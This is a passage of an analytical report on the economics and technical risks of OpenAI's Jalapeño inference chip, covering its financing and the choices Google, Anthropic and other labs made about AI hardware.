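Reported prices make a saving of this size plausible. In October 2025, Fortune put the chips for one gigawatt of computing capacity at about $35 billion. The chips for OpenAI's 10-gigawatt project with Broadcom could cost up to $180 billion, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent of them*. That works out to at most $18 billion per gigawatt, about half of Fortune's figure.

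The saving is smaller for a complete data centre. In August 2025 Jensen Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Reuters (2025). If the lower figure includes $35 billion of chips, the rest of the site costs $15 billion. The whole site would then cost $33 billion with Jalapeño, 34% less than $50 billion. But in OpenAI's tests Jalapeño also did at least 1.5 times as much work per kilowatt as Blackwell at peak throughput. Dividing $33 billion by 1.5 gives a cost of $22 billion for the same work as a $50 billion Nvidia site, or 56% less.

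This calculation mixes prices from different years, and "chip production" may leave out network switches and host computers that the Nvidia figure includes. It also compares Jalapeño with Blackwell, but Vera Rubin nearly matched Jalapeño in tokens per dollar in early tests. Tan's 50% figure is therefore believable for the GPUs that most labs were using in June 2026, but nothing published so far supports it for Nvidia's newest generation.

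Huang makes the opposite claim in Wccftech's *"I Produce The Lowest Cost Tokens In The World" Says NVIDIA CEO*. He concedes that Nvidia's machines are expensive but argues that they produce the cheapest tokens. Axios also reports that Nvidia's chips can have a lower total cost of ownership (the cost of buying and running them) because they are so powerful. Huang and Tan both have something to sell, but both can be right if Tan is comparing Jalapeño with last year's GPUs and Huang is comparing Rubin with most other companies' chips.

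### When power is the limit

For a lab that can't get more electricity, performance per watt can be worth more than a discount. At the same one-gigawatt site, with $35 billion of Nvidia chips and $15 billion of everything else, chips that did the same work at half the price would save $17.5 billion. Chips that cost as much as Nvidia's but did 1.5 times as much work per watt would save $25 billion, because matching their output with Nvidia's chips would take another half-gigawatt site.

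That comparison assumes the lab could build the other site. If it can't, the efficient chip gives it 50% more tokens to sell, while the half-price chip only saves money. Suppose the Nvidia site earns $10 billion a year. The efficient chip would raise that by $5 billion, while the half-price chip would save $3.5 billion a year over five years.

Very little of this benefit comes from a lower electricity bill. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year costs about $600 million, while $35 billion of chips that last five years cost $7 billion a year. But a lab that needs more power may have to wait years for a larger grid connection.

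For the same reason, an inefficient chip can make each token more expensive even if the chip is free. With free chips, the one-gigawatt site would cost $15 billion, or 30% of the price of the Nvidia site. If it produced less than 30% as many tokens as the Nvidia site, each token would cost more. According to Shan and colleagues, Huang made this argument at Computex, saying it doesn't make sense to choose the wrong architecture just because the chips are cheaper.

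The extra tokens are valuable only if customers buy them. If the lab had to cut its prices by a third to sell 50% more tokens, its revenue wouldn't change. Friar expects demand to grow as AI gets cheaper and cites the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. OpenAI's shortage of capacity supports her view for now, but a rival with equally efficient chips could force prices down.

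Jalapeño's efficiency advantage may also be temporary. By Shan and colleagues' figures, Rubin's peak four-bit rate is about 15 to 19 trillion operations per second per watt, depending on how much power the operator allows each chip. In its low-power setting, Rubin's peak efficiency roughly matches Jalapeño's. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt in early tests, so its remaining lead depends on memory bandwidth, short data paths and software, but Nvidia can improve its software too.

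### Wafers and memory

An in-house chip needs the same scarce factories, packaging and memory as the chips it replaces. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Axios that a company starting a design now wouldn't have chips for three years, though OpenAI was much faster.

OpenAI's Jalapeño makes sense as long as electricity is scarcer than silicon wafers. Its main die delivers 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations per second, while a Rubin compute die of about the same size, made on the same TSMC process, delivers 17.5 quadrillion. A lab with plenty of electricity but a fixed number of wafers would therefore get about 23% less peak arithmetic from Jalapeño than from Rubin, which would matter most in prefill.

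Memory is the other constraint. Shan and colleagues infer that each pin of Jalapeño's HBM4 carries about 10 gigabits per second. At that rate, a stack's 2,048 data pins deliver about 2.56 terabytes per second, so the chip needs six stacks to reach its 15.4 terabytes per second. The 67,000 chips needed to break even would use about 400,000 stacks, and a full gigawatt would use 4.8 million. If suppliers delivered only 80% of the memory, OpenAI could finish only 80% of the chips, because it can't easily switch a finished design to another type of memory.

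OpenAI can reduce this risk by working with more suppliers. In September 2026 it disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung, and Broadcom's shares fell. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*, questioned whether Samsung had taken anything from Broadcom. Samsung makes both HBM and advanced chips, so it could help OpenAI without replacing Broadcom. But Nvidia wants the same memory, and a second supplier would help only if it had spare capacity.

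### Who pays for the first chips?

Shan and colleagues say that power limits OpenAI more than money does, but OpenAI has struggled to finance its own chips. When it announced the Broadcom partnership in October 2025, a spokesperson wouldn't tell Fortune how OpenAI would pay for it. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at eMarketer, told Reuters that the deal would probably need several kinds of funding, including support from Microsoft. Unlike OpenAI's deals with Nvidia and AMD, the agreement involved no investment or shares. A lab that replaces merchant chips with its own may therefore avoid paying a supplier's margin but lose a source of capital.

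In spring 2026, Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information that OpenAI and Broadcom had announced their chip project without working out how OpenAI would pay for it (*OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag*). Broadcom would finance the first phase only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips. Gardizy's main source was an internal memo, which The Decoder attributes to the OpenAI executive Sachin Katti. Other outlets' accounts of the dispute trace back to her article.

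According to more of the article quoted in Newsquawk's *OpenAI's AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*, Microsoft would put the chips in its own data centres and rent them back to OpenAI. A person involved in the talks said that a commitment from a company that creditworthy would reassure Broadcom that it would get its money back. According to the memo, Microsoft could decline, which would change the terms of the financing.

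Forty percent of $18 billion is $7.2 billion. According to The Decoder, Katti called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" and a long-term burden, but wrote that it would apply only to the first chip and that OpenAI would go ahead for strategic reasons. OpenAI would have to pay Microsoft for the use of its money and credit, on top of Broadcom's margin, which would reduce the saving that justified the chip.

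Financing can cost more than the design. On $18 billion, each extra percentage point of interest adds $180 million a year, so five or six points would add about $1 billion. OpenAI was a risky borrower. The Decoder reports that SoftBank had to cut a planned loan backed by OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders couldn't reliably value a private company.

The chip is also poor security for a loan. If a borrower defaults, a lender can rent the borrower's Nvidia GPUs to almost any AI company. Jalapeño is for OpenAI's use only and depends on OpenAI's software, so it would be worth much less to anyone else. Exclusivity keeps a useful circuit away from competitors, but it probably also makes the chips more expensive to finance.

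Microsoft had a similar concern about the data centres. According to Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips Hits Snag*, OpenAI wanted them optimised for its chip, while Microsoft preferred its standard, more versatile design. If a chip arrives late or a tenant leaves, the owner of a versatile site loses less money because it can install other hardware.

According to the AI Fire newsletter *OpenAI's Secret $18B 'Jalapeno' Gamble*, the $18 billion covered 1.3 gigawatts, the same capacity Tan projected for 2027. That is about $14 billion per gigawatt, or roughly $17,000 per chip. If this is right, the $25,000 per chip assumed in the break-even calculation was too high.

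The dispute didn't stop the project. At the June unveiling, Axios reported that Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to have the first chips in commercial use by the end of the year. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft ever made the commitment Broadcom wanted.

Broadcom has since sought more than $50 billion elsewhere to finance OpenAI's chips, approaching the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, according to Now Finance's *博通尋求500億美元融資 為OpenAI訂購晶片提供支持*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The talks were reported to be at an early stage, with a deal expected by the end of 2026 that could cover several gigawatts.

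In October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to a larger deal for another lab, providing $63 billion for Anthropic's purchases of AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom (ServerNews, *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*, 2026). Anthropic has no chip of its own yet, so these are presumably Google's TPUs, which should be easier to rent out again after a default because other companies also use them. For OpenAI, $50 billion would pay for about 3 to 3.5 gigawatts of chips at $14 billion to $18 billion per gigawatt, around 40 times the 83 megawatts needed to recover the cost of the design.

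## What if model research changes course after the chip is designed?

The break-even calculation assumes that the chip will suit the lab's models for as long as the lab runs it. The biggest technical risk of designing a chip is that it won't. According to Dylan Patel, people at the labs don't know what architecture they will be using in a year, and a chip has to last much longer than that.

OpenAI fixed Jalapeño's circuits by tape-out in November 2025. Patel describes hardware as a five-year investment. On that basis, chips installed at the end of 2027 will run until about the end of 2032, seven years after tape-out.

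| Date | Jalapeño | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts and a KV cache of 70 kilobytes per token |
| 2025 | Circuit design, then tape-out in November | gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of 128 experts per token, and half its layers attend only to the last 128 tokens |
| 2026 | Tests on samples; first deployment planned | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 384 experts and a cache of 890 bytes per token; Kimi K3 uses linear attention in three layers out of four; agents bring longer contexts |
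| End of 2027 | Most of the early production | Unknown |
| 2028 | Successor planned | Unknown |
| About 2032 | Retirement after five years | Unknown |

All the changes in the 2026 row came after OpenAI had committed to its chip's circuit design. Some don't harm a finished chip; a smaller KV cache, for example, only frees memory. Sparser experts are harder to accommodate because they need more traffic between chips, and nobody can add network links to a finished chip.

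Customers' usage changes faster than models do. Shan and colleagues note that prompt lengths, cache hits and speed targets all change within a day. Longer contexts also shift work from the feed-forward blocks to attention, so hardware with a fixed split between the two is efficient only near the context length its designers planned for.

Google has already had to rebuild a network because models changed. Its training systems connect TPUs in a 3D torus, a grid in which every row of chips closes into a ring. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, explain that this suits the training of dense models, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. In a mixture of experts, any chip may need to reach any other. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may have to go halfway round all three rings:

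8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

For the TPU 8i, Google chose a different network layout that connects the same number of chips with at most 7 hops between any two. It also replaced the SparseCores, circuits that speed up irregular memory lookups, with an engine that combines results from different cores during decode. Google could make these changes because a new generation was due, but the older TPUs in its data centres keep their original network.

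### The best chip for the wrong model

Patel compares the danger to a local minimum in machine learning. Training improves a model in small steps, and it can get stuck at a point where every small step makes the model worse, even though a much better point exists elsewhere. A lab that keeps adjusting its chips to its models, and its models to its chips, could get stuck in the same way, because a better kind of model that needed a different chip would look worse than the models it already has.

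In the Sequoia Capital interview, Patel accepted that a good specialised chip will beat Nvidia's GPUs on the models it suits, but he doubted whether those models will last. For example, Cerebras's SRAM-based chips generate answers very quickly, but he doesn't think OpenAI's models will fit on them if the models grow beyond 10 trillion weights and have to handle contexts of a million tokens.

For now, most accelerators are too similar for a wrong guess about future models to be ruinous. Patel says Nvidia's GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips share one layout, with a large logic die in the middle, HBM on two sides, and connections to the network and host computer on the other two. He expects chips and models to diverge, which would increase the risk.

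Co-design can also shorten the useful life of a lab's existing chips. According to Patel, Google fitted one generation of Gemini to the TPU v6e and is fitting the next to the v7, and a model moved back to the older hardware is "really not that great".

An invented example shows how the odds work. Suppose a specialised chip does 1.5 times as much work as a general chip of the same price on the architecture its designers expected, and 0.6 times as much on any other. It is the better purchase only if it spends more than 44% of its working life on the expected architecture. If q is the chance each year that the lab switches to something else for good, then

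average output = 0.6 + 0.9 × average of (1 − q)ⁿ

where n is the number of years since the design, averaged over the chip's years of service. The general chip's output is always 1.

| Yearly chance of a switch | Two-year wait, five years of service | One-year wait, five years of service | One-year wait, three years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
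| 30% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

With a two-year wait, the specialised chip breaks even if the yearly chance of research changing course is about 15%. Nobody knows the real chance, but 15% doesn't look high, because several developers replaced most of the full attention in their models during the two years covered by the first three rows of the timeline. Retiring chips after three years instead of five is an expensive remedy. At $14 billion per gigawatt, it raises the yearly cost of chips by 67%, from $2.8 billion to $4.7 billion, for 8% more output in the 20% row.

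### What Nvidia hears from its customers

Patel thinks Nvidia's chips will always be more general than anyone else's because Nvidia has many customers who care about different things and tell it what they need. A lab that secretly designs a chip for itself is the chip's only customer, so it relies on a single forecast of what its models will need.

How much this matters depends on whether labs make the same mistakes. If the typical error of one lab's forecast is σ, the error of an average over n labs is

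σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With five labs whose errors are independent, the average is off by 45% as much as a single lab. With a correlation of 0.5, it is off by 77% as much. AI labs read the same papers and hire one another's researchers, so the second figure is probably nearer the truth.

An average across labs is also useful only if their models are heading in roughly the same direction. If OpenAI's models are much sparser than Anthropic's, as Patel says, the average describes neither, and Nvidia has to build a chip that is tolerable for both. Nvidia's forecasts are also vaguer because its customers withhold some details of their models.

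A lab that designs its own chip can replace some of the information it loses about other developers' models. It can study open models, though only months after their developers made the design choices, and OpenAI still talks to the chip vendors it buys from. But a lab can't easily replace early warning of what closed competitors are planning. If Anthropic found a much better kind of attention and wanted circuits for it, Nvidia might hear about it years before OpenAI did.

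### A general chip, a newer chip or new kernels

OpenAI dealt with the uncertainty about future model research by making Jalapeño a general inference chip. This is the most convincing response, but it weakens the case for co-design, because a chip that suits everyone's models benefits less from knowledge of one lab's models.

Even a general chip assumes that future models will multiply large matrices and read a lot of memory. Patel says a start-up founded by Naveen Rao is trying to change the chip, the software and the model together, possibly with analogue circuits and a different class of models. He says it definitely won't work quickly. If it did work, Jalapeño would be at as much risk of becoming obsolete as a GPU.

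A lab can also replace its chips often. OpenAI plans a new version every year from 2028, but that won't shorten the two years or so between Jalapeño's tape-out and volume production, so there will always be one or two finished designs on the way that can't be changed. Increasing purchases each year helps more. If a lab keeps its chips for five years and buys the same number every year, the newest generation makes up 20% of its fleet. If it doubles its purchases each year, the newest makes up 52% and the newest two make up 77%. Chips from a generation with a design mistake then soon become a small part of the fleet, unless growth stalls just after the lab buys them.

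The cheapest way to adapt a finished chip to new models is to have AI write new kernels, as OpenAI did to get unplanned models running on Jalapeño. But a kernel can only bring a chip closer to its peak rates. If a new kind of attention reads twice as much data per token and memory bandwidth is already the limit, the chip will run it at half the speed, however good the code is. Patel thinks that even Nvidia's software advantage now comes less from its code than from the open models designed for its GPUs.

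Chip vendors can use AI to write kernels as well. AMD said in *AAI 2026* (2026) that it and Anthropic would use Claude to optimise workloads for AMD's GPUs. AI that programs well therefore makes it easier to compensate for a wrong forecast with software, and also easier to switch from an in-house chip to another company's.

### How Google hedges

A lab can protect itself most directly against a change in model research by continuing to use other companies' chips. Anthropic plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI455X GPUs, and OpenAI is working with AMD to optimise GPT-class workloads on the same chip. Google should need this protection least because it has designed TPUs for more than a decade, yet it runs several chip designs in parallel and rents GPUs from a competitor.

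Patel says that Google has three TPU programmes with different architectures: one with Broadcom, one with MediaTek, and a third, very different one that he wouldn't describe. Other sources support the first two. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the TPU 8t and 8i as distinct systems, with different networks and 128 and 384 megabytes of SRAM respectively. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* and heise online both report that Broadcom designed the 8t and MediaTek designed the 8i.

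The third programme is less certain. The Next Web's *Google is in talks with Marvell to build custom AI inference chips* (2026) reported in April that Google was discussing a memory processing unit and another inference TPU with Marvell but had not signed a contract. Patel's third design may be one of these two chips.

Google has other reasons to run several programmes. Both outlets point out that having several partners strengthens its negotiating position. Google would also want separate chips for training and serving even if it knew exactly what its next model would look like. But Gupta and Mugazambi say that each chip supports the full range of work from training to serving, so Google can move work between them if it has misjudged how much of each kind it will have.

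Few labs could afford this. The Next Web gives Google's projection for 2026 as 4.3 million TPUs. At $1 billion per design, the figure used for the break-even calculation, three designs would add about $700 to the cost of each chip. For OpenAI, with about a million chips in 2027, they would add $3,000 per chip, nearly a fifth of what it seems to be paying for each one.

The rented GPUs belong to SpaceX, which owns xAI. Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* cites a SpaceX filing on the deal, which gives Google access to 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029. Google will pay about $30 billion in total, or about $11.50 per GPU per hour. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 GPUs, or about $5.30 per GPU per hour, according to Fortune (2026). Patel attributes the difference to Anthropic signing earlier, but the contracts may also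 cover different GPUs.

Google called the rented GPUs bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for companies, according to The Next Web. Patel presents the rental as a sign that even Google wants general-purpose chips, but a company that is short of chips will rent whatever it can get, so the contract is weak evidence of a hedge against changes in architecture. Patel's better evidence is that some of Google's projects outside Gemini mainly use GPUs. He suggests drug discovery or the self-driving company Waymo as possible examples. Google seems to have decided that its own chips don't suit some kinds of AI well enough.

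A lab that rents chips can sometimes shift part of the risk to their owner. Patel says the price in Amazon's Trainium deal depends on how well the chip performs, and the customer can cancel if the chip performs badly enough. A lab that designs its own chip has nobody to make such a deal with.

### Research that suits the chip

A lab can also avoid a mismatch by steering its research towards models that suit the chip it has. It is then hard to tell what the lab has missed, because nobody pursues the ideas that do not suit the chip.

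Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even when other ideas are better. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers knew how to train deep networks by the 1980s, but the method became practical only after they began using graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas.

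Suppose researchers find a method that needs 20% less arithmetic for the same quality, but the lab's chip runs it at only 60% of its usual speed. The new method then takes a third longer than the old one (0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33), so the lab may drop it, even though it would take a fifth less time on a chip that suited it. DeepSeek, for example, dropped a logarithmic number format that didn't suit Nvidia's Hopper chips.

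Steering model research towards designs that suit existing chips can also be worthwhile. Mamba, an alternative to attention published in 2023, summarises earlier text in a state of fixed size, but its main calculation couldn't use a GPU's matrix units. In *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), Tri Dao and Albert Gu restricted the form of that calculation so that most of it became matrix multiplication. The new version, Mamba-2, was somewhat less flexible, but its core layer ran two to eight times as fast. The speedup made a much larger state practical, and Mamba-2 remained competitive with ordinary transformers.

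No AI lab has said publicly that it gave up a promising architecture because of its own chip, but labs rarely publish the ideas they reject, so this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Jalapeño should restrict OpenAI's researchers less than a training chip would, because they can still experiment on GPUs. Google's researchers trained the first transformer on eight Nvidia GPUs in 2017, even though the company already had TPUs.

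OpenAI is more likely to feel the pressure when it decides which models to sell. If a better model ran on Jalapeño at 60% of the usual speed, OpenAI would need 67% more chips to serve the same customers. With gigawatts of Jalapeño installed and no spare power for more chips, it might well choose a weaker model that runs at full speed.

Nvidia's designs put the same kind of pressure on labs that buy GPUs. If several labs built chips very different from one another's, each lab might try fewer kinds of model, but together they might try more than if they all used GPUs.

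### One chip for one model

The Canadian start-up Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, the most extreme form of specialisation. Its co-founder Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that its first chip, the HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, a figure from the company's own tests. If the weights average four bits, a chip that read them from memory would need about 68 terabytes per second of bandwidth to match that speed, more than four times what Jalapeño has. The HC1 needs no HBM. According to Bajic, it costs a twentieth as much to build as current hardware and uses a tenth of the power.

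The chip can run only that model, although customers can adjust it with small add-on weights. It stores the weights in a mixture of three and six bits, which Bajic concedes lowers the quality of the answers. The model, Llama 3.1, dates from July 2024 and was already 19 months old when Taalas presented the HC1 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*).

Taalas says it can now turn a new model into silicon in two months. It changes only two of the chip's metal layers, according to The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’*, which also notes that new models arrive almost monthly. If a model is worth serving for a year, its chip is useful for ten months. This approach could suit a small model with one stable job, such as transcription, much better than a lab's flagship. A lab would also have to include its complete weights in the layout it sends to the foundry, which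 conflicts with keeping the model confidential.

Bajic planned a mid-sized reasoning model for spring 2026 and a frontier model on a second-generation chip for the winter. AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas in August, and its announcement gave no performance figures for either model. AMD completed the purchase in November for about $2.9 billion (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions Taalas has yet to meet. AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs, which can run any new model.

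## Why have other labs chosen differently?

Google has designed its own AI chips since 2013. Anthropic built some of the world's strongest language models on chips from competitors. Meta and Microsoft have had chip programmes for more than five years and still buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. All of them could have followed OpenAI's reasoning about cost, co-design and secrecy, so their choices are some evidence of how much each reason matters.

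| Company | Who designs its chips | What the designers can learn about its models | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google, with Broadcom and MediaTek | Anything, since they work for the same company | Eight TPU generations, which run Gemini and which other labs rent |
| Anthropic | Mainly Amazon, Google and Nvidia | A good deal in Amazon's case, probably less in the others | Frontier models, but no chip of its own |
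| Meta | Meta with Broadcom, and Nvidia | Anything, for Meta's own chips | One cancelled chip, then several that mainly run recommendation models |
| Microsoft | Microsoft with a partner, and Nvidia | Microsoft's models and OpenAI's | A late second chip, in service since January 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia and Huawei | Most of it, because DeepSeek publishes its designs | An in-house chip in early development |
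| xAI | Nvidia | Unknown | No accelerator of its own |

### Google's head start

Google started work on its first TPU after calculating that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would need twice as much computing power. It installed the chip in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reported that the chip ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and CPUs of the time.

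The TPU's designers could consult Google's model teams freely, but they still gave the chip too little memory bandwidth. Jouppi and colleagues found that four of the six programs they studied spent most of their time waiting for memory, and estimated that an ordinary GPU's memory would have made the TPU about three times as fast.

Later generations contain clearer examples of co-design. One is bfloat16, a number format that Google's AI researchers developed and that its chips supported from 2017. It keeps the range of a 32-bit number but far less of the precision, which neural networks turned out to tolerate. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. Bfloat16 has 8 of them and the older 16-bit format has 11, so

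(8 / 11)² = 0.53

and the new multiplier needs about half the space. Neither team could have had this saving alone, because the researchers had to show that models would still train and the designers had to build the circuits. Google described the format publicly, and Nvidia added it to its GPUs in 2020.

Google built the SparseCores, which it dropped from the TPU 8i, for its recommendation models. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reported that these circuits made such models 5 to 7 times as fast while using only about 5% of the chip's area and power. The paper also shows how quickly Google's needs changed. Transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, did not exist when Google surveyed its TPUs in 2016, but by October 2022 they made up more than half of the work on the TPU v4.

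Access to the model teams let Google's designers correct mistakes in the next generation of chips, though it did not let them predict far ahead. Google has had eight generations to make such corrections, while a lab with one chip has not had this benefit yet.

Google also rents TPUs to its competitors, and Anthropic alone has promised it more than $120 billion. Google evidently cares more about this income, and about spreading its design costs over more chips, than about keeping the chips from a rival. It may still keep its best kernels and its plans for Gemini to itself, and because it owns part of Anthropic, it also gains when Anthropic does well.

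### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the prospectus that the company has committed at least $542 billion to future computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum amounts Anthropic owes three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. The table's last column comes from Fortune (2026) and describes the position in June.

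| Supplier | Minimum commitment | Share of the three | The supplier's own chip | Its stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 44% | TPU | About 14% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 40% | Trainium | Estimated in the mid to high teens |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 16% | Maia | An investor, share not stated |

All three suppliers train models that compete with Claude. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, and that this "could inform their competitive strategies". The warning is the closest either OpenAI or Anthropic has come to naming confidentiality as a problem with suppliers, but it doesn't mention model architecture. In a prospectus, companies also list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out.

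Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners build and manage data centres and Anthropic leases the computing equipment from them. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic could use any company's chips at these sites, so it evidently thinks it can become less dependent on the cloud companies before it has its own chip.

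The suppliers' stakes give them some reason to be careful with what they learn. Fortune put Anthropic's value in June at $965 billion. If a leak had reduced that by 1%, Google's stake would have lost about $1.35 billion. But Google might gain more than that by using what it learned to improve Gemini, so its stake doesn't rule out misuse.

Anthropic also protects itself by being able to move jobs between chips. It has built software that decides which of its four kinds of chip should run each job, and Forlini quotes the company as saying that this took "years of significant investment". When Anthropic announced a larger TPU deal with Google and Broadcom, it said that having several kinds of chip lets it match each workload to the one that suits it best. In the same announcement, it called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", which is hard to reconcile with Dylan Patel's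 statement that Anthropic trains mainly on TPUs. Both could be true if the phrase describes a commercial relationship more than Amazon's share of the training.

A lab that runs one model on several kinds of chip needs separate kernels and testing for each. In August and September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced part of the problem to TPUs. An error in Google's compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next token. Anthropic worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. A lab in that position has to show a competitor's engineers at least the failing code.

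### What Anthropic did for Trainium

Anthropic's work with Amazon is the best evidence that a lab can take part in co-design without owning the chip. In a report on the partnership, SemiAnalysis describes Anthropic as "heavily involved" in designing Trainium and says that Trainium2 was becoming something like an Anthropic custom chip. The report, written before OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, names Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the only labs about to benefit from close co-design of hardware and software.

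SemiAnalysis also says that Trainium2 lags behind Nvidia's systems in many ways. The chip suited Anthropic because it offered high memory bandwidth for its total cost, and Anthropic planned to do a lot of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the lab adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is decode, so memory bandwidth limits much of the work even though the work counts as training.

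Suppose such a chip has half the bandwidth of a GPU at 40% of the total cost. It then provides 25% more bandwidth per dollar (0.5 / 0.4), so any work limited by bandwidth costs 20% less. The chip could be the better purchase for that work even if it were worse than the GPU in every other way.

Nobody outside the two companies knows how much Anthropic told Amazon about its models. In November 2024 Anthropic said it was working with Amazon's chip designers on future generations of Trainium, writing low-level kernels for the chip, and contributing to Neuron, the software Amazon supplies with Trainium. Anthropic could keep its own kernels private, but anything it added to Neuron went to Amazon. Its advice on future chips would have been of little use unless it reflected its plans for future Claude models.

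Amazon listened to Anthropic, whereas several start-ups that OpenAI approached from 2017 did not listen to OpenAI. The most likely reason is that Anthropic is such a large customer. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Claude was running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon could design for Anthropic's needs knowing that Anthropic would use the chips.

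Anthropic has influence over Trainium, but the same commentary points out that Amazon holds the rights to the design and decides how to manufacture it. It also points out that Anthropic has no part in designing TPUs, even though it is one of Google's largest outside customers for them. Amazon can sell Trainium to anyone, including OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic's advice made Trainium better at running large language models, OpenAI will benefit too.

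Amazon has kept improving the chip. Fortune (2025) reported in December that a Trainium3 system has more than four times the computing power of its predecessor and nearly four times the memory bandwidth. The new system contains 144 chips and the old one had 64, so each chip improved by roughly a factor of two. Computing power and bandwidth rose by similar amounts, which roughly preserved the balance that had suited Anthropic. Amazon was already working on Trainium4.

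### Anthropic's own chip

It is less obvious why Anthropic now wants its own chip if renting chips and having a say in their design served it so well. The project is still small. In July the company was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing the chip, but *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) describes the work as early-stage and reports that Anthropic had not committed to a design. 虎嗅网 reports that the talks concerned Samsung's 2-nanometre process, and that Anthropic was also talking to Microsoft and to Fractile, a British start-up, about using chips.

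Samsung can make the processor, supply the HBM and package the two together, and no other company can do all three at this level. It is also an investor in Anthropic. However, its share of the contract chipmaking market is much smaller than TSMC's, as SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) notes. Broadcom does a lot of business with Anthropic, but the deals it has announced concern Google's TPUs, and there is no good evidence yet that it is working on Anthropic's own design.

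According to SiliconANGLE, designing the chip together with its future models might help Anthropic because a standard accelerator may have slightly more or slightly less memory than a model needs. The lab then either pays for memory it doesn't use or has to spread the model over an extra chip.

The company hopes that Claude can do much of the engineering. One job listing describes training environments in which Claude would learn to verify chip designs, with an emphasis on formal verification. Engineers usually test a circuit by simulating it on a sample of inputs, but a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the circuit is right for every input. Few engineers have the skills to do it, so a small team could hire far fewer people if a model did it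 well.

In November, shortly before its listing, Anthropic told potential investors that its team of 15 was using Claude to design chips faster than companies such as Nvidia and AMD. It has also asked several makers of chip-design software for their proprietary design data to improve Claude, according to 金融界's *Anthropic IPO前展示借助Claude加速芯片研发能力，称可缩短定制芯片研发时间* (2026). These software makers now face the same problem that labs have with chip vendors, because the data would be most useful to a customer that might one day compete with them.

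So far the project commits Anthropic to very little. If each of the 15 people costs $1 million a year, the team costs $15 million a year. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or about $15 million every six hours. At that price, a chip team is worth having just to negotiate better with suppliers, or to find out whether Claude can design chips. The team's existence is therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic values owning a design. A tape-out or a large wafer order would be much better evidence.

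An in-house inference chip would also affect only a limited part of Anthropic's spending at first. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers. Halving the cost of serving customers would have saved less than $1.5 billion, or less than 17% of the bill. The potential saving is larger, because reinforcement learning counts as research spending and much of it is decode, which an inference chip could also handle.

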